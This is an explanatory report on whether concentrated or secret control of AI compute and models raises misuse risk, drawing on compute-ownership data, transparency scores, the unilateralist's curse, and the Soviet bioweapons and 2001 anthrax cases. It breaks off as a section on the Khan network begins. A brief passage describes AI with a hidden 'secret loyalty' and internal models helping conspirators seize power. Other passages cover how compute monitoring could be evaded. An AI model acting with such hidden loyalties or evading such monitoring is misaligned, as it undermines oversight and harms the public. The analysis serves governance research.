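# Does concentrated or secret control of AI compute and models raise the risk of misuse?

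## Concentration, secrecy and the routes to misuse

Building and running the most capable AI models takes data centres with large numbers of specialised chips. A handful of companies own most of those chips, and a slightly different handful use them to build the strongest models. Staff at the companies that build the models generally use a new one before anyone outside does, and some models are never released to the public. Researchers who study AI risk have asked how this arrangement affects the chance of misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by attacking other people's computers on a large scale, making a weapon, or seizing power.

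Concentrating control of AI compute and models could raise or lower the risk of misuse. With fewer holders, there are fewer people who could misuse AI and fewer points of access to secure. But each holder can do more, has fewer equals able to stop it, and may be able to act without outsiders noticing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, takes neither side and says the outcome depends on accountability, on whether people can contest decisions, and on who holds authority in practice. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers the narrower question of whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). It calls the overall effect of merging very unclear, but tentatively guesses that it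 would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralisation, still grants that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on safety standards.

### Concentration without secrecy, secrecy without concentration

Misuse is people's deliberate use of a capability to cause serious harm. An AI system that causes harm against its instructions is a separate problem with separate remedies, even when the harm looks similar. Concentration means that few independent actors hold a capability, or that one holder has a large share of it. Secrecy means deliberately keeping outsiders from learning that a capability exists, how powerful it is, who has access to it or what they do with it. Opacity is broader and includes any case in which outsiders don't know these things, whether or not anyone intended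 that.

Control can be concentrated without being secret, though people tend to conflate the two because the same organisations often practise both. For example, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and this is public knowledge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, bases part of its enforcement scheme on that fact.

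Secrecy can exist without concentration. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than were needed to trigger it, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell no one. He also assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, think it plausible that others kept quiet for similar reasons. If so, several unconnected people were keeping the same secret. Knowledge of the hydrogen bomb was both secret and concentrated. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and none disclosed it. An open-weight model is neither secret nor concentrated, because anyone can download, run and alter its weights, the learned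 numbers that make up a trained model.

The effect of secrecy also depends on what the holder conceals. If a company conceals the existence of a new frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time), outsiders can't demand tests of it or prepare for it. If the company announces the model but withholds its test results, outsiders know whom to question but not how worried to be. If it publishes the results but not its customer list, it could secretly be supplying a security service with a version that has no safeguards. Even if it names every customer, it may not disclose how they use the model.

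Governments made the same sort of choice about the hydrogen bomb. Their tests showed that it existed and how powerful it was, but they kept secret how it worked. Such knowledge is an information hazard, meaning that spreading it creates a risk even though it is true. Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders varies from case to case, as the dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 showed.

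A developer has options between hiding a model and selling it to everyone. Internal use means that the developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to chosen outside organisations. Exclusive access means that a small group has sole use of capabilities that nobody else can match. The public can know that a model exists and how powerful it is even if only fifty organisations have access to it, while a company that uses a model only internally may have told nobody it exists.

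### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

In AI, compute means the specialised chips that train and run models, and the data centres that hold them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real performance varies with the task.

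Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its earlier estimate put the same five companies at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. Their share rises in both versions. Because the starting figure also changed, revisions or rounding probably explain some of the difference between the estimates, and a difference of a point or two is too small to rely on. The data do not cover every owner and leave out chips smuggled past export controls.

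Owning a chip is different from using it. When a developer rents computing power from a cloud company, Epoch's researchers credit the chips to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of what they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch's staff therefore built a second dataset, which they describe in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It gives these estimates of the compute that five developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025:

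| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The widths of those intervals also partly reflect how little the companies disclose. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, with about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind the upper bound is two and a half times the lower, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or some five million H100-equivalents. It says that about half of its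 machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to other firms, including Anthropic, and much of the rest is used to rank search results, videos and advertisements. Owners even rent to direct competitors. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Chip owners and their tenants both matter to the risk of misuse. An owner can refuse a tenant or cut the power, but the tenant decides what runs on the chips day to day. The 71% figure helps identify who could shut the chips down, but the table is more useful for identifying who could cause serious harm with an AI system or have one stolen.

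By that second measure, control is less concentrated than the ownership figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, Epoch's analyst puts the world total in operation at 16 million, which gives the five a 38% share. With a two-quarter delay, the total drops to about 12 million and their share rises to about half. These shares may grow. In the analyst's naive illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the industry, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80% within five.

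### How much outsiders can see

Since 2023, researchers based mainly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have scored AI developers on what they disclose. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution, use and effects. Seven companies supplied reports on themselves. The researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. After scoring, they let the companies respond and improve their disclosures.

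The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 recorded in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall from 58 comes from changes in how companies were scored and which ones were included. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time, made several of them stricter and added four companies, two of which came last. But some of the fall looks real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit a report, against 74% the year before. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, including Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

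The breakdown of the scores is more useful than the average for thinking about misuse. Developers tend to publish tests of what their models can do, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Six of the 13 developers (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero in the category that covers basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. The index has indicators on users and uses, including a company's five largest business customers, its five largest government contracts and a sample of the requests that people send. Wan and colleagues list usage data, economic impact, training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The index can reveal very little about hidden models because the team scores companies on their flagship models. The nearest indicator is whether a company publishes a roadmap.

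A low score is evidence that a company discloses little, but only weak evidence that it is deliberately hiding something. The company may simply not have bothered to disclose more, and Wan and colleagues find that a company's effort strongly affects its score. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score either. The five open-weight developers outscore the eight closed ones as a group, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download, scored 32 and 26.

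### Four routes to misuse

Four kinds of actor can use a dangerous capability against people: its controller, an insider, an outsider who steals or buys it, and an outsider who builds it covertly. Concentration and secrecy raise the risk from each of them in some ways and lower it in others, and these effects differ in size.

A **controller** is the person or group with authority over a capability, such as a company's leadership or a government. Controllers can misuse the capability without breaking the rules, because they write the rules. Having fewer controllers makes it less likely that one of them will misuse the capability, but one who does faces fewer rivals with comparable tools, or none if access is exclusive. Secrecy mostly helps such a controller, because courts, regulators and journalists cannot object to misuse they don't know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on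 the governance of internal use, warns that AI systems inside a company plausibly run with less oversight and fewer safeguards than the versions it sells, and that a small group of conspirators could use them to overthrow an elected government.

People who want to hide a plan have to limit how many others know about it, so a plan that needs many people is hard to keep secret. AI that does the work of staff would weaken this constraint, especially if the AI had a secret loyalty (a built-in, hidden disposition to serve one person or group).

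**The insider.** An insider uses authorised access against the controller's rules, as when an engineer copies the weights onto a drive or an administrator switches off the safeguards for a friend. Concentration reduces the number of workplaces where this could happen, but it may not reduce the number of people who could do it, since one enormous project could employ as many as several smaller ones. It also increases what each of them can reach. Need-to-know rules, the usual form of secrecy inside an organisation, keep most employees away from the dangerous parts, but they also leave colleagues unable to judge whether unusual activity around them is normal. A programme that officially does not exist is unlikely to have an outside auditor, or anyone a worried employee can call.

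Whoever has a copy of a model's weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Every extra holder is another target, and a sensible thief goes for the one with the weakest security. If there are few holders, each can spend more on security, but each is also a more valuable target. Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that centralising would probably make it harder for China to steal model weights but might also prompt China to try harder. Forethought also notes that one project would have fewer systems but not necessarily fewer components to secure, and that it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. The case for concentration seems stronger when the risk is theft than when it is misuse by whoever controls the model, but it depends on the few holders actually spending the money on security.

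When several companies sell access to AI, a buyer refused by one can try another. A lone seller's refusal is final, but if it screens carelessly, it can supply every customer it should have refused. Customers may also get more than access through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

Secrecy protects a capability from thieves who do not know it exists. Some capabilities depend entirely on secrecy. For example, a zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and it loses most of its value to an attacker once the maker learns of it and users install the fix. But if a secret capability is stolen, a holder who never admitted to having it cannot easily warn the people the thief may now attack.

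**The covert builder.** A covert actor is a person, group or state that hides its acquisition or use of a capability. Concentrated chip production helps authorities guard against such actors. Besides ASML, the supply chain depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of high-bandwidth memory. With so few factories, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication to a monitored data centre, and that states could halt production as a last resort.

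Finding chips that have left the factory is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Identifying a chip's owner doesn't reveal where the chip is, and Epoch had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

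Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A cluster that size should be conspicuous, but a state could perhaps power it off the grid, since an aircraft carrier's reactors can produce electricity on a similar scale. The paper also reports that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If that rate held for five years, the same electricity supply would support ten times the computing power.

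Other methods do not depend on size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how suppliers' records could reveal a data centre, which needs many specialised parts besides chips, and how whistleblowers could expose a project even if its managers had split it across small sites.

It is uncertain how long the supply chain will stay so easy to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better algorithms may reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires, and that more countries may start making their own chips. Concentration encourages the second, because a state that depends on foreign chips has a strong reason to produce its own. Secrecy among lawful developers also has mixed effects. It can keep someone who wants to build dangerous AI from learning how to do it, or even that it is possible. But if lawful developers hide their data centres too,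 an unexplained building with large cooling units will not look especially suspicious.

### The unilateralist's curse

The most general argument for keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands is what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and all of them want only the common good. Each estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

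In their model the step has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N people sees V\* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that any one person takes a harmful step for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let V\* be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single person then wrongly acts with a probability of about 16%. With four people, the chance that someone acts is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as N grows. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish. The group's average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the true value as people are added.

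Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism four governments had kept secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Their dissent alone was enough to end the secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues add that it is perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

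Under their proposed "principle of conformity", people in such a position should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by deliberating together, deferring to a vote or an institution, or requiring a higher estimated value before they act. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.

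*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but objects to how people cite it, because the result assumes that people act naively on their own impressions. A rational person would reason that her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, and that their silence is evidence against acting. Suppose 15 people could each publish a paper, each has an impression of whether publishing is good that is right 75% of the time, and each would publish at anything better than even odds. In equilibrium, someone with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. By the essay's formula, the chance that a harmful paper gets out is then about 43%, compared with 99% if all 15 act naively. With three rational people instead of 15, the chance would be almost exactly the same.

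That remedy works only for people who want to avoid doing harm. Someone who intends harm learns nothing useful from others' restraint and has no wish to defer to them. The simple formula therefore still holds for deliberate misuse despite the objection, with p now the probability that a given holder is malicious. The curse in its original form applies to the related question of who will disclose a secret.

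Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working version of the paper, acknowledge that their principle of conformity could have prevented Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought that he should not leak them, so a faithful conformist in his place would have kept quiet. Their other example is a cartel of mafia bosses, where the public is better off if any one boss may leave on his own judgement. They also concede that it is not at all clear from history that conformity would have done more good than harm, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes much of this concession. When a controller misuses AI, the curse is mostly helpful, because the more people know what the controller is doing, the likelier it is that one of them speaks up.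 Secrecy keeps that number small, which protects a crime as well as it protects a weapon's design.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the chance of misuse rises with the number of holders of a dangerous capability. If each holder has a 1% chance (p) of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of n holders does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is 3.0% for three holders and 26.0% for 30.

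Dispersion therefore makes at least one misuse about 8.8 times as likely (26.0% divided by 3.0%, calculated before rounding). Concentration is worse only if misuse by one of the three does more than about 8.8 times as much harm as misuse by one of the 30. If secrecy weakens the checks on the three, so that each has a 3% chance of misuse instead of 1%, the chance of at least one misuse among them rises to 8.7%, and the break-even harm ratio falls to about 3.0.

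| Holders | Yearly chance of misuse, each | Chance of at least one misuse | Harm ratio at which concentration becomes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 26.0% | (comparison case) |
| 3 | 1% | 3.0% | 8.8 |
| 3, in secret | 3% | 8.7% | 3.0 |

Whether a ratio of 8.8 is large depends on how harm grows with compute. If the same stock of compute is split equally, each of three holders has ten times as much as each of 30. If harm were proportional to compute, concentration would be slightly worse even without the secrecy, and more than three times worse with it. If harm levels off, for example because a modest cluster is enough to do the damage, dispersion is worse. If harm rises steeply, because a holder far ahead of everyone else meets no resistance, concentration is much worse. Nobody has measured this relationship for AI.

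The calculation rests on doubtful assumptions. It treats the holders as independent, but they buy from the same suppliers and answer to the same few governments. If one order or shared flaw led to misuse by all of them at once, the chance of misuse would be 1% with either three or 30 holders, and the break-even would be 1. The calculation also treats the holders as equals, but Epoch's median for OpenAI is nearly three times its median for SpaceXAI, and p surely varies more than that.

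It also leaves out theft. A single successful theft of model weights, passed on or sold, could move the risk from the row for three holders to the row for 30, or to something worse, even if none of the original three did anything wrong.

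## The Soviet germ weapons programme and the 2001 anthrax letters

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme to make them. In 2001 someone killed five people in the United States by posting anthrax spores, and the Department of Justice later concluded that the killer was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. These cases illustrate two of the four routes to misuse, by the controller in the Soviet case and, if the department is right, by an insider in the American one.

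### A banned programme with a civilian front

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. By the late 1960s the work had stagnated, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, later claimed that the military command considered ending it. The United States ended its own offensive programme on President Nixon's order of November 1969. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Soviet leaders decided some time between 1969 and 1971 to rebuild theirs around genetic engineering. When they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, they were already breaking its most important provisions.

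Much of what outsiders know comes from *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, they drew on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British documents. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book puts the workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

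A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation but reported to the Ministry of Defence. The civilian cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large and genuine biotechnology industry that made medicines and dietary supplements. Biopreparat ran the supposedly civilian part of the weapons programme, while the ministry kept its own military institutes.

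Officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, it was illegal. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn how their superiors made decisions or what the weapons were for. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former staff how the government had meant to use the weapons, the staff could only guess from what military colleagues had told them, and many guessed that the target was China. Senior people may have known little more. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed high-level Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy, and the two volumes of results do not contain the words "biology" or "biological". Some of the planners may have kept quiet on purpose, but Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that only a few people on the General Staff knew of the programme when its expansion was being discussed.

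The programme involved tens of thousands of people, yet the first defection came 17 years after the treaty was signed. This was partly because the work was compartmentalised, so someone who knew one laboratory's work could disclose little about the rest. Staff also had a reason to think the work was justified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked some former weapons scientists about this, and all of them had attended compulsory briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but they had little means of checking what they were told.

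It is harder to tell what the leaders themselves believed. Nixon's government had let American and foreign reporters watch the destruction of its stocks. In August 1972 it also showed a Soviet delegation around former weapons laboratories that it was converting for cancer research, though the delegation's head complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for projects they favoured.

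Some scientists had their own reasons to play up the threat. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership to back the new programme, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West's. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was influential.

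According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest that US intelligence operatives spread false stories of a secret American programme after 1969, and that the Soviet Union increased its production of an anthrax weapon partly because its officials believed such a programme existed. Secrecy probably helped the Soviet programme to grow as well as to stay hidden, because the few officials who knew of the plans had almost no way to dispute a false account of what the Americans were doing.

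Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from Biopreparat, reached the West in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the treaty. But as Zilinskas wrote in an earlier article, the defectors and the scientists who spoke out in Russia could describe only the ostensibly civilian part. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part, and outsiders still know much less about it.

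### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. The Western press reported the outbreak early the next year. US agencies attributed the deaths to an accidental release of spores from a military laboratory in the city, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988. They described 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin cases, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three of his later collaborators took part in the meetings. They found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

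They got it after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked relatives and friends where the victims had lived and worked. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, which was close to the number of deaths the Soviet physicians had given, though the physicians had been wrong about the cause.

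The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the patients, living and dead, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked outside the strip but lived in it. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

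Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to fix the date. They had attended classes for military reservists at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April and going home each evening. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, according to the city's airport records, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from the north, between four in the morning and seven in the evening. It blew that way in fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of the month. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

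The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores, which is stronger evidence against meat as the cause than the dates of the animal deaths. If meat had caused the outbreak, animals should have been infected before people. The earliest animal deaths for which the team found a diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April, a day after the first human case. But other documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, so the dates alone don't settle whether meat was the cause.

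Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. That seems fair for the place and date of the release. But his team interviewed nobody in Compound 19, and could not establish what its staff had been doing or how the spores got out. Zilinskas attributes the outbreak to an accident at a production plant. The authorities soon closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan, and the programme continued for more than a decade.

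Secrecy about the release probably led to more deaths. The military did not tell the civilian authorities or the public about it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 of the 66 victims had died by the end of that day, according to the dates Meselson and colleagues give for each patient. They could date the first symptoms of 50 of the dead, and 39 of those fell ill on 9 April or later. An immediate warning could have reached most of these people a week or more before they needed a hospital.

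Nobody can say how many people it would have saved. Once the city's doctors knew about the anthrax, they handed out antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. But officials also put up posters about bad meat and burned uninspected meat at roadblocks. Officials at the facility later told Russian newspapers that they had not known of any escape. If that was true, ignorance caused the delay at first, although no outsider could have entered the compound to check.

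### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but had weak provisions for verifying compliance, investigating suspected violations and punishing violators. According to Zilinskas, governments widely understood these weaknesses only when the Soviet programme came to light, in 1989 and more fully in 1992. Without inspections, Western governments and experts argued about the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade. A group of academics did much to settle the argument by interviewing bereaved families after the fall of the Soviet government, which had denied responsibility.

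Officials classified the programme so highly because it was illegal, which means the ban may even have made it more secret. Secrecy also had a military use, because an adversary could not prepare defences against weapons it didn't know about, though such weapons could not deter it either.

Inspectors had difficulty getting access even with President Yeltsin's support. He tried to close the programme in 1992, and that September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its facilities, but the Ministry of Defence kept its biological institutes running and their work secret. Since Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russian officials have maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Zilinskas worried in 2016 that the closed institutes might be the basis for a new offensive programme. He cited their secrecy, their likely stocks of old weapon strains and Putin's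 remarks about future "genetic" weapons. This evidence justifies suspicion, but without access to the institutes, outsiders cannot tell whether their work is offensive or defensive.

Inspections might not have been enough. After the 1972 tour, the Soviets suspected that the Americans had moved their weapons work to universities and companies, and no visit to an empty laboratory could disprove that. In the Soviet Union, inspectors would have had trouble telling offensive from defensive research, because scientists often did both in the same institutes. Inspectors would have learned more from talking freely to staff than from looking at equipment, and staff eventually exposed Biopreparat.

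### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Twenty-two people caught anthrax, and five of them died, including two postal workers in Washington. The notes inside were written as if by Islamist extremists.

The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland and had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines. He died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. He had denied involvement, and his family and some friends continued to insist he was innocent, according to the San Mateo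 Daily Journal.

The department's case against Ivins starts with genetic tests, which it says showed that the spores in the letters descended from a batch he had made and kept in a flask known as RMR-1029. Few people had ever had access to the batch, even counting those at two other American laboratories to which he had sent samples, and investigators say they ruled out everyone but Ivins.

The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. In the days before each mailing, Ivins worked alone in the laboratory late at night. He did not normally do this, and he could give investigators no good reason. He feared his vaccine programme would lose its funding. When the FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories, he submitted ones the department considers questionable. The department also points to his serious mental health problems and his habit of posting packages under false names from distant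 post offices.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agrees that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which Ivins had worked with. But it finds that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. According to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), David Relman, the review committee's vice-chair, told reporters that the evidence supported a link but "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship".

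Other findings weakened parts of the case against Ivins himself. The genetic evidence that one of his disputed samples came from somewhere other than the flask was weaker than the department had stated. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how long the preparation had taken or what skills it required, although the department had relied on both his night hours and his rare expertise. The committee took no view on anyone's guilt and was not asked to judge his emails or behaviour, so its review did not weaken that evidence. But investigators had concentrated on Ivins and a few colleagues largely because of the flask.

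Even if the Department of Justice named the wrong man, the spores probably came from a laboratory. The strain came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and the department knows of no natural outbreak of it since. The Army institute received it first, and laboratories around the world later obtained it. The sender most likely worked at one of these laboratories, or got the material from someone who did. However, tests at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme gave inconsistent signs of the strain's DNA, and the National Research Council called for a more thorough review of those tests.

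### How far secrecy was to blame

The Soviet government hid a whole programme from other countries and most of its own officials, while the US government was open about the Army institute and its work on anthrax. Whoever sent the letters needed to hide only their own actions, and public knowledge of the institute did nothing to prevent that. If the department's account is right, a rule against working alone with dangerous material would have helped more, and a similar rule might help AI companies guard against insiders who have access to unreleased models.

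The Soviet case is also not a straightforward example of misuse. The 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, far more than the letters caused, came from an accident. The deliberate wrong was preparing weapons of mass killing in breach of a treaty, and there is no good evidence that Soviet forces ever used the weapons of the post-1972 programme. Secrecy made those preparations possible on an enormous scale, but we can't infer from one programme how often such preparations end in an attack.

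A defender of secrecy could reply that it also kept dangerous knowledge from others, and there is some evidence for this. Shortly after the Second World War, the American scientist Theodor Rosebury published an article and a book on biological warfare. Some of the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed called these the main reason that the Soviet government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. Scientists later argued over whether publishing the bird flu papers carried a similar danger. But Soviet scientists took their knowledge elsewhere when Soviet control weakened after 1991. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, and many went to better-equipped laboratories in the West, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

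But this is a reason to hide how the weapons worked, not to hide the whole programme or give the people of Sverdlovsk a false explanation of what was killing them. The government could have told doctors about the release on the day it happened without publishing anything useful to a weapons maker.

More countries with germ weapons would not obviously have helped either. Soviet advocates of the programme justified it by pointing to an American one that no longer existed, and a real one would have strengthened their case.

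The American response to the letters raises a different objection, that expanding biodefence gives more people access to dangerous pathogens. If the attacker was an insider, a larger programme means more people could do the same, however open the programme is. The Department of Justice says that Ivins's vaccine programme was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the letters. That fits the objection, but one programme's revival doesn't show how many more people gained access, and better screening could have reduced the risk from each of them.

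Wide access also made the attack harder to trace. The FBI had to gather samples of the strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad, and investigators considered more than 1,000 people as possible suspects. One was Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army institute, who became publicly known as a person of interest in 2002. The Justice Department later conclusively ruled him out.

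On the other hand, the spread of expertise helped the investigation. Twenty-nine government, university and commercial laboratories assisted the FBI, and an independent committee checked the results and published its objections. The doctors in Sverdlovsk had no outside laboratory to consult, and the KGB took their records.

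## The A. Q. Khan network and the spread of centrifuge technology

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs and makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. States guarded the technology because the same machines can enrich uranium for either use. A reactor needs uranium with 3% to 5% of that isotope and a bomb needs about 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

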